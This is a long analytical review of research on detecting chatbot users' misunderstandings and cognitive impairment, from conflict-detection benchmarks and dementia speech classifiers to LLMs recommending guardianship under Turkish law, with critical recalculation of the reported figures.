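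The study tested 16 models in two ways. In the first, each model replied to the user, and another model judged whether the reply recognised the conflict. On average, 19.79 percent of replies did, and the best model reached 31.67 percent. In the second, each model had to classify the user's latest message as a normal continuation, an open change of mind or an unstated conflict. The models identified 25.00 percent of the unstated conflicts on average, and the best model, Kimi K2.6, identified 53.33 percent. They often classified the conflicts they missed as normal continuations.

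The test apparently contained 60 conflicts, because each model's scores on them are multiples of one sixtieth, and Kimi K2.6 found 32. With so few cases, small differences between models mean little. The 16 models tested also don't include the strongest models of late 2026. And the weakness may be easy to reduce, because a small model that the researchers trained on about 2,500 synthetic examples did better on the full benchmark than Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable Claude model in the comparison.

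These models often failed to check a new request against earlier ones, even when instructed to look for conflicts. This doesn't show that models fail to recognise misunderstanding, because the users in the test had not necessarily misunderstood anything. The father's two requirements conflict, but he could hold both without any false belief, since he may have booked a babysitter.

Still, a similar check might help with some chatbot users. If Arthur wrote in March, "I know you're only a program," and in May, "Mind the step when you come," the two messages would conflict much like the children and the jazz, and it would be reasonable to ask him about it. But if he has believed since the first day that Rosie lives in Leeds, his messages may all be consistent, and a program that compares them only with each other won't detect his mistake about Rosie.

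### Misunderstandings that the speakers miss

Outsiders sometimes find misunderstandings that the people involved have missed. *Corpus of Cross-lingual Dialogues with Minutes and Detection of Misunderstandings* (Čechovič, Komorníková and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings of online meetings between people who spoke different languages and relied on machine translation. Annotators read English translations of 14 two-person meetings and marked the misunderstandings. The speakers had given no sign of noticing 42.9 percent of them.

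The researchers also gave the transcripts to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that is now several generations old. They report that it found misunderstandings with 77 percent recall and 47 percent precision, but their own counts give the reverse. Gemini found 122 misunderstandings, missed 137, and flagged 36 passages that the annotators rejected. So 122 of its 158 flags were correct (77 percent precision), and it found 122 of the 259 misunderstandings the annotators identified (47 percent recall).

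In conversations held through translation software, only about 30 percent of the misunderstandings that annotators marked were of a kind that might have arisen without it. Bad translations caused a larger share, and technical faults and delays caused the rest. Such errors often leave visible traces, for example when one person answers a question that the other hasn't asked. The annotators could mark only what showed in the transcript, so nobody knows how many misunderstandings they missed.

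*Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue* (2025) has a better way to find hidden misunderstandings. It uses recordings in which one person describes a route to another, and each has a slightly different map that the other can't see. The researchers have both maps, so they can compare the landmark the speaker meant with the one the listener had in mind. A language model made most of these comparisons, on about 13,000 expressions. Only 1.8 percent led to a misunderstanding, but the rate was 12.0 percent for one kind of difference between the maps.

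Abbaschian reports that the trouble was worst where the maps showed different numbers of the same landmark. If one map has two lakes and the other has one, both people can say "the lake" and continue without noticing that they mean different lakes.

A chatbot's developers know what the program is and what it can do, but they have to infer what a user believes about it from what he writes. They do know where those beliefs are likely to be wrong. For example, patients may think that a nurse is watching, and users of companion apps may think that the companion can visit.

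### What tutors and explainers look for

Tutors also know the right answer and have to work out what the student believes. In *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue*, Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) built a system to do this. A language model suggests misconceptions that might explain what a student has said, then the system selects those closest in meaning to the dialogue and ranks them. On real conversations from a tutoring platform, it did better than the simpler systems tested.

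This approach suits chatbots better than counting repairs, because it looks for specific mistakes and doesn't require the person to feel confused. There are also far fewer likely mistakes about a chatbot than about school mathematics. But the approach is harder to apply to chatbots, because Arthur might go for weeks without writing anything right or wrong about Rosie, whereas pupils constantly give answers that a tutor can mark.

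A student who seems to understand may still fail at the next step. *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues* (2026) describes a student with a fairly high estimated knowledge of 0.64 who gets the next question wrong when its difficulty rises from 0.62 to 0.72. An estimate of what somebody knows predicts their next answer poorly unless it also accounts for the difficulty of the question. For example, "What will happen on Sunday?" seems to be a harder question than "What is Rosie?", which is easy.

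The tone of a conversation can also mislead. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) tested five language models as mathematics tutors in more than 5,000 dialogues. A language model acting as judge rated 81.3 percent of the tutoring as successful, but only 42.1 percent of students in the same dialogues then solved a new problem that tested the same point. The judge's ratings had matched people's reasonably well, so human readers might have rated the tutoring just as highly. Similarly, a user could thank a program for patiently explaining what it is and still not understand the explanation.

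Even when a user is plainly confused, programs don't always respond well. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) cites a benchmark in which language-model tutors often answered confused students with vague comments or changed the subject. The paper also cites a different dataset in which human teachers resolved the confusion in about 89 percent of conversations, mainly by asking questions that led the student step by step.

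Research on explanations distinguishes how well listeners think they understand from how well they actually do, as the QuIC questionnaire does for cancer patients. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) calls these subjective and objective understanding, and counts being able to use an explanation as part of understanding it. On this view, an explainer has to check the listener's understanding throughout the conversation.

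*Emotion-sensitive Explanation Model* (2025) proposes a system that watches for irritation or surprise while it explains something, and opens a clarifying dialogue when it detects either. That would catch many listeners who are struggling, but it would miss Arthur, who believes Rosie is coming and won't be irritated or surprised until she fails to arrive on Sunday evening.

Some confused users leave without saying anything. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* that real people often abandon a task halfway because they are confused or no longer trust the program, whereas the simulated users in many tests carry on politely to the end. The researchers asked models to predict where real users had stopped in 735 conversations, each eight turns long. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose the right turn 10.7 percent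 of the time, compared with the 12.5 percent expected from picking a turn at random. A developer who tests a confusion detector on simulated users will therefore miss one of the most common things confused people do.

### Misunderstandings that nobody notices

Abbaschian describes a 1995 classification by the linguist Per Linell, in which a misunderstanding is overt if the participants recognise it at once, covert if they recognise it only later, and latent if they never do. Repeated prompts, clarification requests and signs of irritation are good ways to find overt misunderstandings, because they all depend on somebody noticing that something is wrong, even if they can't say what.

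A user who holds a false belief without doubting it shows none of these signs. He replies promptly, his answers fit the questions, and he says thank you. By most measures in this field, he is a satisfied user. A user who keeps asking "Are you real?" looks far more troubled, but he at least has doubts about what he is talking to.

A user's confusion may show only after its source has become hard to reconstruct. Abbaschian recounts that the anthropologist Lucy Suchman called this kind of error a "garden path." By the time Arthur complains that nobody came, the message that first led him to expect someone may be weeks old.

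What remains is to look for things that a user would be unlikely to write if he had understood. Some possible signs are:

- plans that presuppose a body, such as buying a cake for Rosie or giving directions to the house
- money or presents that are meant for the program itself, such as help with its rent
- messages that assume somebody is on duty, such as "I'll wait till the nurse has read this"
- questions about errands that the program has no tools to do, such as "Have you rung the surgery yet?"
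- a decision to drop a pharmacist's advice because the program disagrees
- concern for the program's health or sleep.

The last sign is by far the weakest, since people also feel sorry for robots they know are machines, and a user who wishes Rosie good night may just be polite. A plan that includes a date, a cost or a journey is better evidence of confusion, because people seldom spend money on a pretence without knowing it is one. Nobody appears to have measured how often any of these signs correctly identifies a confused user.

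The invented messages below show what each method could catch.

| What the user writes | What would probably catch it | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "You've lost me. What did that last part mean?" | The classifier for confusing replies | What he takes the program to be |
| "What time is Rosie coming on Sunday?" and later "Rosie Sunday, what time?" | The repeated-prompt formula | Whether he expects a person |
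| "Are you real?", three times in one evening | A search for that question, but not the formula | Whether he believes the answer |
| "I know you're only a program," and two months later "Mind the step when you come" | A check for conflicts between early and late messages | Whether he forgot or was joking |
| "I've got a cake in for when you get here" | A check for plans that presuppose a body | Whether one explanation would be enough |
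| "Come on Sunday, and bring the King" | The same check, probably by mistake | Whether any of it is serious |
| "Thank you, that's very clear," from a man who thinks a nurse wrote it | Nothing | Everything that matters |

The man in the last row might reveal his belief in a later message. Otherwise, the program could find out only by asking who he thinks wrote the reply, and his thanks give it no reason to ask.

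A check for plans that presuppose a body also depends on the checking program's instructions. If the model playing Rosie has a developer's description that gives her a flat in Leeds and a fondness for cake, nothing in that description conflicts with Arthur's plans. Wang, Zhu and Ning propose having a separate model read the conversation and detect conflicts before the chatbot replies. In Arthur's case, that second model would need a true description of the product, including the fact that Rosie has no body and cannot come on Sunday.

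## Detecting cognitive impairment from speech and text

When messages don't reveal what a user believes about a chatbot, a developer might instead check them for signs of dementia. Dementia changes language in well-studied ways, and researchers have trained programs to detect some of these changes. The best programs do well on recordings of people describing a picture but worse on speech that is closer to conversation, and hardly anyone has tested them on typed chats.

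### How dementia changes language

*Explainable and Generalisable LLM-based Cognitive Decline Detection with Spontaneous Speech* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the early signs of Alzheimer's disease in speech. People pause and hesitate more, struggle to find words, repeat themselves and use a smaller vocabulary. They also use vague expressions and misuse pronouns. A woman who wants to say that her son fixed the boiler might say, "He did the, um, the hot thing, he did it."

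People's speech may also become less coherent. In *Cog-TiPRO*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) collected commands that older Americans gave at home to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Some of these people had mild cognitive impairment, which leaves a person largely able to manage daily life. A language model picked out examples as typical of this group, including "turn off the rock" and a request for thunderstorm sounds straight after a division sum. Some people also made the same request three or more times within half a minute, although Alexa had already answered.

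Healthy people do all these things too. Someone might finish her accounts and then want thunderstorm sounds to fall asleep to. So a detector has to rely on how often these signs occur and in what combination.

### From a recording to a verdict

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Generalizable Cognitive Impairment Detection with Speech-Based Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe a typical modern system. It works in six steps:

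1. The program gives all recordings the same format and volume, removes silence and background noise, and cuts the speech into short pieces.
2. A speech recogniser turns the pieces into a transcript.
3. An audio model converts the sound of each piece into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents it, and the program averages these lists.
4. A language model converts the transcript into a second embedding.
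5. The program joins the two lists and rescales every number to (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum), using the smallest and largest values in the training recordings.
6. A classifier, trained on recordings of people with and without impairment, turns the joined list into a verdict.

Accuracy fell from 92.4 to 74.8 percent without the rescaling in the fifth step. The first step is more questionable because it removes silences, and long pauses are among the best-known signs of dementia. Cui and colleagues' system works directly from the sound instead of a transcript, partly to keep pauses and intonation.

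### Describing a picture

In most of this research, participants describe the "Cookie Theft" picture, in which a boy on a tipping stool reaches for biscuits while a sink overflows behind a distracted woman. *CAtCh* (2025) suggests basing a standard screening test on this task because it is short and simple.

Huang and colleagues tested their system on 119 people who had done this task. It detected 53 of the 59 people with cognitive impairment and wrongly flagged 3 of the 60 without it, for an accuracy of 92.4 percent. The six people it missed tended to have milder impairment. They averaged 23.2 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point test on which 24 or more counts as normal, while those it detected averaged 19.8.

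The 92.4 percent figure may be too high. The researchers tried four classifiers, and the one that did best on these 119 people had done worst in earlier checks within the training data, where it scored 77.0 percent. The classifier that did best in those checks scored 89.9 percent on the same 119 people.

Huang and colleagues also trained the system on one public dataset and tested it on another. Accuracy stayed at about 91.5 percent in both directions, though one of the simpler classifiers dropped to 66.2 percent. This is a mild test, since both datasets contain English speakers describing the same picture, and some speakers may appear in both. Huang and colleagues describe the two groups as distinct and count 393 recordings, but Cui and colleagues, who merged the same datasets, count 330 participants. Cui and colleagues may have left out some recordings for other reasons, but if the difference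 of 63 comes from people who appear in both datasets, the system had been trained on recordings of some of the people it was tested on.

Cui and colleagues tested their system on new recordings of 166 people at two Beijing hospitals, who named animals, described two pictures, and talked about themselves for three minutes. The system had to classify each person as normal, mildly impaired or demented, categories the researchers based on cognitive test scores. It was 89.3 percent accurate on the English picture descriptions and 85.7 percent on an older Chinese dataset, but only 50.7 to 63.8 percent on the new recordings, depending on the task.

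Three categories are harder to tell apart than the two in the English data, but the older Chinese dataset also has three, so the number of categories can't fully explain the low accuracy on the Beijing data. The Beijing group also contained more mild cases. The system did best when people talked about themselves, the task most like a conversation. When Cui and colleagues trained it without three of the Beijing tasks and tested it on those, it scored between 53.8 and 57.6 percent. They present this as successful transfer to new tasks, and accuracy did hold up, but it was already low.

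In *Technological Advances in Detecting and Managing Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults*, Asif, Khan and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view of the wider field, including brain scans and recordings of brain activity. They argue that many of the high accuracy figures come from small datasets, each collected at one site, and would probably be lower in rigorous tests elsewhere.

### Interviews by a program

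*Conversational AI for Perceived Cognitive Decline Screening in Older Adults* (Gautam, Sargent and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying an ordinary typed chat. A chatbot interviewed 153 Americans aged 55 and over about their lives, including school, work, weddings and friends. The researchers then tested whether several language models and older kinds of classifier could identify from the answers who had cognitive decline.

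Before the interview, participants answered the question "Do you believe you're experiencing cognitive decline?" Fifty-three said yes and 100 said no. The researchers used these answers as labels, without a diagnosis. They tested 18 combinations of language model and method on the 31 people set aside for the final test. The best combination, which used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, classified 23 of them correctly, or 74.2 percent. A program that always answered "no" would have classified 20 correctly. Because the test group was so small, the 95 percent confidence interval for the best result runs from 56.8 to 86.3 percent.

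Some of the interview questions also asked about decline directly, such as whether people had noticed changes in their ability to stay on track in conversations. A model could do fairly well just from the answers to those questions. A classifier that used questionnaires, a cognitive task and personality scores instead of the interview got 27 of the 31 right, though some of those questionnaires also ask about decline. The interviews barely predicted how people did on a timed test of mental speed.

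Self-reported cognitive decline is a particularly poor proxy for whether a user misunderstands what they are interacting with. Someone who worries about their memory may double-check what a chatbot tells them. People whose dementia has left them unaware of their decline would report none, so a detector trained on self-reports would learn to classify them as healthy.

*Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (Breithaupt, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a voice agent built on the language model Claude 3.5. The agent interviewed 30 memory clinic patients with suspected dementia or milder impairment before they saw a specialist. Eighteen brought someone who knew them well. The agent covered about 30 topics, such as memory, falls and mood. It allowed up to five seconds of silence before speaking again, and up to ten after questions that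 needed a longer answer.

In 25 cases the researchers could compare the agent's interview with the specialist's. A neurologist and two trained colleagues read the transcripts and decided which of 32 symptoms each patient had. From the agent's interviews alone, they identified 83.5 percent of the symptoms that were present and reported none that were absent, leaving aside symptoms that remained unclear. The agent typically failed to raise an important symptom with 13 percent of patients, compared with 30 percent for the specialists.

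These percentages concern symptoms, not diagnoses, and people did the judging. The agent asked good questions, which is useful because a patient may deny having hallucinations and then describe one when asked for details. Similarly, the imaginary Arthur calls Rosie an AI and then mentions the cake he has bought for her visit. But the agent also cut short seven of the 30 interviews because it mistook something in the conversation for a request to stop. Relatives spoke for a smaller share of the conversation than they did with the specialists, and in a private chat they would not be present.

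### Everyday use

Qi and colleagues tested detection in conditions closer to everyday use. Fifteen people aged 65 or over used Alexa at home for 18 months, each giving about 47 commands a week. Eight had mild cognitive impairment, defined as a score below 26 out of 30 on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short test of memory, attention and language. The best of six versions of the detector was 73.8 percent accurate, compared with 53 percent for labeling everyone impaired. That difference amounts to about three of the 15 people.

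*CogDrift-4D* (Vaish, Veeramalla and colleagues, 2026) used video as well as sound and words from seven sessions with 35 people, apparently from the same project. The system was 73.3 percent accurate, plus or minus 13 points. The sessions lasted 40 to 75 minutes and consisted of set tasks, so they were not much like everyday use.

Vaish and colleagues also report the test scores of seven participants, four of whom moved between "impaired" and "healthy" at least once in 18 months. One scored 22 at the first session and 28 at the last. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but the labels are clearly unstable. Qi and colleagues took their labels from the first assessment, which would have put this person in the impaired group throughout.

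A user's habits can also change for reasons other than a change in cognition. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026) follows one adult with Down syndrome who used the device at home for nine months. Over time, the user retried commands less often and found ways of speaking that worked. A detector that counted repeated requests might have recorded this as a cognitive improvement, although the user had only learned to use Alexa.

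Some researchers simulate data because real data is scarce. *Cogniscope* (2025) generates dialogue for imaginary people with cognitive decline by inserting fillers such as "um", vague phrases and changes of subject, at a rate of about 10 percent for mild impairment and 30 to 40 percent for early Alzheimer's. Testing a detector on this dialogue would measure how well it recovers the designers' assumptions, which may not match how real patients speak.

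| Study | What people did | What the label was | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Described a picture | Cognitive impairment or normal | 92.4 percent of 119 people |
| Cui and colleagues, Beijing data | Named animals, described pictures, talked about themselves | Three groups, from test scores | 50.7 to 63.8 percent |
| Gautam and colleagues | Typed answers to a chatbot interviewer | Own opinion of whether they were declining | 74.2 percent of 31 people |
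| Breithaupt and colleagues | Spoke to an interviewing agent | Symptoms, as judged by readers of the transcripts | 83.5 percent of symptoms present |
| Qi and colleagues | Gave Alexa commands at home | Score below 26 on one test | 73.8 percent of 15 people |

No study appears to have tested a detector of diagnosed impairment on ordinary typed conversations with a chatbot, and results from speech may not apply to them. Huang and colleagues' system reached 85.7 percent from transcripts alone, so much of the information is in the words, but the people in those transcripts were all talking about the same picture. Chatbot users write about different topics, and they can correct a sentence before sending it or let the phone correct it.

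### Other reasons for unusual language

Speech recognition can be less accurate for people with cognitive impairment. Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, used two versions of Whisper, a speech-recognition model, to transcribe 83 older adults reading commands to Alexa. The word error rate is the number of words Whisper replaced, missed or added, divided by the number the person said. It averaged 0.12 for people without impairment, 0.14 for those with mild impairment and 0.32, or about one error for every three words, for those with dementia.

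Quieter speech and a less steady voice were associated with more transcription errors. The larger version of Whisper narrowed the gap, and newer recognisers may narrow it further. But these people were reading set sentences aloud, and free speech is usually harder to transcribe.

Cohn and colleagues also cite a study in which dementia detectors did better when the speech recogniser's mistakes stayed in the transcript, because the mistakes were a clue. This is worrying because recognisers also do worse with speakers of African American English, people using a second language, and people with Down syndrome or slurred speech. A detector that has learned to associate garbled transcripts with dementia might flag a healthy person because of their accent.

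Typing avoids this problem, unless the user dictates, but it doesn't avoid the others. Qi and colleagues' signs of impairment include missing tense endings, short commands and little variety in word choice. A healthy man writing in his third language, or one who left school at ten, might show all of them. Gautam and colleagues note that education and culture affect scores on the standard cognitive tests, so schooling can distort the labels as well. If a test wrongly labels people with little schooling as impaired, a detector trained on those labels will learn to do the same.

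Slow speech is also an ambiguous sign of impairment. Cohn, Weakley and Lanzi (2025) point out in *Speech rate as a biomarker of cognitive impairment in technology‐directed tasks* that people generally slow down when they talk to technology. A detector trained on conversations between people could mistake this slower speech for cognitive decline.

Hearing loss can make a person's answers seem incoherent when they have only misheard the question. In *Cognitive Reablement Using Digital Voice Assistants for People Living With Dementia*, a health professional says that many patients with dementia have significant hearing loss and often forget their hearing aids. Tiredness is also difficult to distinguish from cognitive decline. Vaish and colleagues' system measures how much the energy in a person's face and voice fades during a session and treats fading as evidence about cognition, but someone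 who had slept badly might fade quickly too.

Finally, the words being analyzed may come from someone other than the person being assessed. In *Digital Assistive Technology Acceptance and Use by Caregivers of Older Adults*, a carer describes using a voice assistant to set a grandfather's medication reminders, and asking it what a medicine is for when the carer has forgotten. A detector applied to that household's log could attribute the carer's forgetfulness to the grandfather.

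### What a perfect detector would miss

Suppose engineers solved all of these problems. The detector would still report impairment, and the question is whether the user understands the chatbot.

In Ellis and colleagues' survey of hospital patients, about 34 in 100 respondents were wrong or unsure about whether the chatbot was an unsupervised program. *CAtCh* gives an estimate that 19 percent of Americans aged 65 and over have some form of cognitive impairment. As a rough illustration, suppose both rates held among 100 older users. Even if all 19 impaired users were among the 34 who misunderstood, a perfect detector of impairment would miss the other 15. If impairment and misunderstanding were unrelated, it would miss about 27 of the 34, and only six or seven of the 19 people it flagged would have misunderstood.

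The truth is probably between these extremes, since impairment surely makes some misunderstandings more likely. The numbers are only illustrative, because the survey also included younger adults. But improving the detector would not change them, because the 15 people in the first case have no impairment to detect.

A system that detects cognitive impairment would flag users who differ greatly from one another. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, studied how 45 people with diagnosed cognitive impairment used AI systems, mostly for health questions, memory exercises and company. Thirty-one of them, including all 22 with mild impairment, could describe their experiences in an interview. For the other 14, the researchers relied on doctors and relatives. The researchers had sought participants who could communicate, and did not test whether they knew what the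 systems were. Still, someone who can explain when and why she uses a chatbot could probably also answer a question about what it is. Labeling all these users "impaired" would hide a difference that matters for how systems treat them, because the study found that protective limits that helped people with severe impairment could frustrate and restrict those with mild impairment.

### Predicting incapacity in an emergency department

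A detector might be better at judging whether a user understands what they are interacting with if researchers trained it on judgments of capacity instead of diagnoses. Sandlin, Arze and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-Supervision Expectation–Maximization Framework for Identifying Decisional Vulnerability in Older Emergency Department Patients*, tried something similar with the records of 51,195 patients aged 65 and over at a Boston hospital, to alert doctors to patients who might need a proper assessment. They use "decisional vulnerability" to mean signs in the records that a patient may lack capacity.

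The records contained no standard assessments of capacity, so three clinicians read 2,000 patients' charts and tried to judge which patients had capacity. They agreed that 335 lacked it and 373 had it. They classed the other 1,292, nearly two thirds of the patients, as uncertain because the notes contained too little information or the clinicians disagreed.

With so few firm labels, the researchers used a method called weak supervision. They wrote simple rules based on vital signs, urgency, how the patient arrived, and the main complaint, which ChatGPT had sorted into categories. Each rule assigns a patient +1 for a lack of capacity, −1 for capacity, or 0 for neither. The program starts with a guess at each rule's reliability and uses it to estimate every patient's probability of lacking capacity. It then uses those probabilities to revise the reliability estimates, and repeats the two steps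 until the estimates stabilize.

The researchers tested the model on 284 patients with firm labels. It scored a patient who lacked capacity higher than one who had it about 86 percent of the time. The researchers then set a cut-off that would flag no more than 15 percent of all patients. At that cut-off, the model flagged 37 of the 134 patients labelled as lacking capacity and 7 of the 150 labelled as having it.

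These results are weak evidence of how well the model would judge capacity at the bedside. The clinicians based their labels partly on the same vital signs and complaints that the rules used, so the model may have been reproducing their method, as Sandlin and colleagues acknowledge. Of the 335 patients labelled as lacking capacity, 333 had a main complaint that suggested incapacity. Testing only on firm labels also left out the patients a doctor would most want help with.

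The labels don't refer to any particular decision, either. The clinicians looked for signs such as confusion, delirium and severe physical instability, so they were still largely identifying impairment and acute illness. The only record of conversation with the patient that the model used was a short note of the complaint.

To train a detector for chatbot users, researchers would need users' chats and the same users' answers to questions such as what Rosie is and what will happen on Sunday. No such dataset appears to exist. Collecting one would require asking users these questions directly, which may be a better way to judge their understanding than using a detector.

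## How accurate a machine verdict on capacity would be

A machine verdict on capacity can be useful even if it is imperfect, because doctors' verdicts are far from perfect. Sessums, Zembrzuska and Jackson (2011), in *Does this patient have medical decision-making capacity?*, reviewed 43 studies of capacity to make treatment decisions and found that doctors recognised only 42 percent of the patients who lacked it. A program that recognised half of these patients would do better on that measure.

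### What doctors catch and miss

Incapacity affected 2.8 percent of healthy older people and 26 percent of patients on medical wards. The studies excluded people with severe mental illness and, according to NEJM Clinician, used the opinion of a forensic or expert psychiatrist as the correct answer. The 42 percent figure comes from eight of the studies. Barstow and colleagues point out that the doctors may have missed incapacity, or noticed it but been reluctant to diagnose it. Sessums told Physician's Weekly that most doctors lack the training, experience and confidence for the task.

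When doctors did diagnose incapacity, they were usually right. Sessums and colleagues express this as a positive likelihood ratio of 7.9, which comes from a test's sensitivity (the share of people with a condition whom it flags) and its specificity (the share of people without the condition whom it clears):

positive likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

Doctors were 7.9 times as likely to diagnose incapacity in a patient who lacked capacity as in one who had capacity. They recognized incapacity in 42 percent of the patients who lacked capacity, so they must have wrongly diagnosed it in about 5 percent of those who had capacity (0.42 ÷ 7.9), a specificity of about 95 percent. This estimate is approximate because the 42 percent and the 7.9 are both averages over several studies.

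A doctor's diagnosis of incapacity multiplies the odds that a patient lacks capacity by 7.9, the likelihood ratio. On a medical ward, those odds start at 26 to 74, or 0.35, and a diagnosis raises them to 2.8, a probability of about 74 percent. Among healthy older people, the odds start at 0.029, and the same diagnosis raises the probability only to about 19 percent. The absence of a diagnosis provides little reassurance, since on these figures 18 percent of the ward patients whom doctors don't diagnose still lack capacity.

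A structured interview does better. In *¿Cómo identificar pacientes incapaces para tomar decisiones médicas?*, Ciapponi (2012) notes that the evidence on such instruments comes from nine studies with 829 patients. Sessums and colleagues preferred the Aid to Capacity Evaluation (ACE), which asks about the actual decision the patient faces and takes less than half an hour. Its positive likelihood ratio was 8.5 and its negative likelihood ratio was 0.21, so a pass should cut the odds of incapacity to about a fifth of what they were. Together these ratios imply a sensitivity of about 81 percent and a specificity of about 90 percent. The Hopkins Competency Assessment Test had a positive likelihood ratio of 54, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 3.5 to 846.

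General memory tests are useful only at the extremes. A score below 20 on the 30-point Mini-Mental State Examination had a likelihood ratio of 6.3 for incapacity, and a score above 24 had one of 0.14. Scores from 20 to 24 had a ratio of 0.87, so they barely changed the odds.

### Three language models and a medical board

*Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of language models on this task. It used the records of 234 adults whom Turkish civil courts had sent to one hospital between 2018 and 2024. A forensic doctor, a psychiatrist and a neurologist had assessed each person and recommended one of five outcomes under the Turkish Civil Code. The court makes the final decision, so the study measures agreement with doctors, not judges.

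Two forensic specialists summarised each file in a standard format, without seeing the board's conclusion. They left out phrases that would reveal the answer, such as a statement that the person needed constant protection. The researchers gave each summary and the relevant articles of the code to ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, all models from late 2025. Each model had to choose one outcome and briefly justify it.

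| Board's recommendation | People | ChatGPT-5.2 agreed | Gemini 3 Pro agreed | Claude 4.5 Sonnet agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full guardianship for mental illness or deficiency (Article 405) | 154 | 150 (97%) | 147 (95%) | 143 (93%) |
| Guardianship on request, for old age, disability or illness (Article 408) | 27 | 8 (30%) | 8 (30%) | 6 (22%) |
| A legal adviser for certain transactions (Article 429) | 18 | 3 (17%) | 14 (78%) | 3 (17%) |
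| No guardianship | 34 | 31 (91%) | 32 (94%) | 33 (97%) |
| Guardianship for addiction or squandering money (Article 406) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All cases | 234 | 193 (82.5%) | 202 (86.3%) | 186 (79.5%) |

The differences between the models' overall error rates were not statistically significant. When the researchers repeated the whole test a month later, the models gave the same answer in 94 to 97 percent of cases.

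### What the agreement is worth

The board recommended full guardianship for 65.8 percent of these people, so a program that always gave that answer would have agreed with the board 65.8 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for agreement expected by chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. ChatGPT scored 0.64, Gemini 0.73 and Claude 0.60. For Gemini, chance alone would have produced agreement about half the time, and the model achieved 73 percent of the possible improvement over that.

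A rule based on diagnosis alone can cover much of that distance. The board recommended full guardianship for 102 of the 112 people with dementia and 23 of the 24 with moderate or severe intellectual disability. It recommended a legal adviser for 9 of the 12 with mild intellectual disability, and no guardianship for 24 of the 39 with no recorded diagnosis. Someone who picked the most common outcome for each of these groups, and full guardianship for everyone else, would have agreed with the board in roughly 79 percent of cases, which is about Claude's score. The comparison favors this rule because it was derived from the same cases it is judged on. Still, it shows that a model could score well here by judging people by their diagnosis, which assessors must not do under capacity law.

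The models probably used more than the diagnosis. A formula based on dementia, age and a score for everyday activities ranked a person recommended for full guardianship above a person not recommended for it 87 percent of the time. Adding ChatGPT's answer to the formula raised this to 93 percent, although the researchers fitted and tested both versions on the same people.

The models judged each case without speaking to anyone. The specialists on the board had already questioned the person, watched them answer and decided what the answers meant. The sample case in the prompt describes a 72-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease, and includes the forensic doctor's finding that she had difficulty following the interview and the psychiatrist's finding of "impaired insight and judgment". A model given this case already has most of a capacity assessment. A chatbot talking to the imaginary Arthur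 would have to produce such findings itself.

Human experts sometimes work from documents too. Guidance quoted in the Expert Witness Institute's *What does deterioration mean?* requires experts who haven't examined the person to explain how this limits their opinion. In *Macpherson v Sunderland City Council*, a case with paper-based expert evidence reported in New Law Journal's *Presumption of capacity reaffirmed* (2025), the judge reaffirmed the presumption of capacity and found that Ms Macpherson had capacity to conduct proceedings. Clare Brown makes a stronger claim for meeting the person in *‘Gosh, this job is so hard!’*, a study of English social workers, writing that a valid assessment depends on the assessor empathising accurately enough to understand how the person makes decisions.

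The models did worst on Article 408, which lets a person who cannot manage because of old age, disability or illness ask for a guardian. The article applies only if the person asks, but the hospital's files didn't consistently record whether anyone had, so the summaries left this out. The models therefore lacked the fact that most clearly separates Article 408 from Article 405, and the instructions didn't allow them to answer that they needed more information. Newer models might reason better about these cases, but they would still lack that fact if given the same summaries.

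That explanation doesn't apply to Article 429, which requires no request. ChatGPT and Claude each agreed with the board on only 3 of the 18 people for whom it recommended a legal adviser. Gemini agreed on 14, so the summaries apparently contained enough information. ChatGPT and Claude did well when a person needed full guardianship or none, and badly when the person needed something in between. An assessment matters most for the people in between, since few doctors would need help with the others.

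The errors also tended to restrict people too much. Aydogan and colleagues report that about 66 percent of the three models' 121 errors, or 80, were confusions between Article 405 (full guardianship) and Article 408 (guardianship on request). The models failed to recommend full guardianship only 22 times when the board had recommended it, so in at least 58 of the 80 they must have recommended full guardianship when the board had preferred guardianship on request. Those 58 are about 24 percent of the models' 240 verdicts on people for whom the board had not recommended full guardianship. But the researchers also report a specificity of 82 to 90 percent, which would make that share at most 18 percent, so some of their figures must be wrong.

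The study's safety check caught very few of these errors. It was meant to flag any answer that recommended full guardianship without clear grounds or without properly considering a milder measure, but it flagged only 4 of 702 answers. In a sample of 60 cases, specialists rated 84 percent of the models' explanations as adequate. A model can evidently give a plausible explanation for restricting someone's freedom too much, so reading the explanation is a poor way to find the error.

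A model's self-reported humility is also a poor guide to its reliability. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human experts on how much support to give people with neurodevelopmental disorders. The models' self-ratings for intellectual humility were much higher than the experts', averaging 41 points against 29, but they were unrelated to how consistent the models' decisions were.

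### The same detector in different groups

The Turkish courts had sent people for assessment because somebody already doubted their capacity. A chatbot that checked all its older users would mostly be checking people who have capacity, so a larger share of its flags would be wrong, even if it were just as accurate.

Suppose a developer built a detector with a sensitivity of 0.85 and specificity of 0.90. It would be about as accurate as the ACE, and much more accurate than the speech detectors researchers have tried in everyday use. The table shows how it would classify 10,000 people from each of three groups, using the rates of incapacity from Sessums and colleagues' review.

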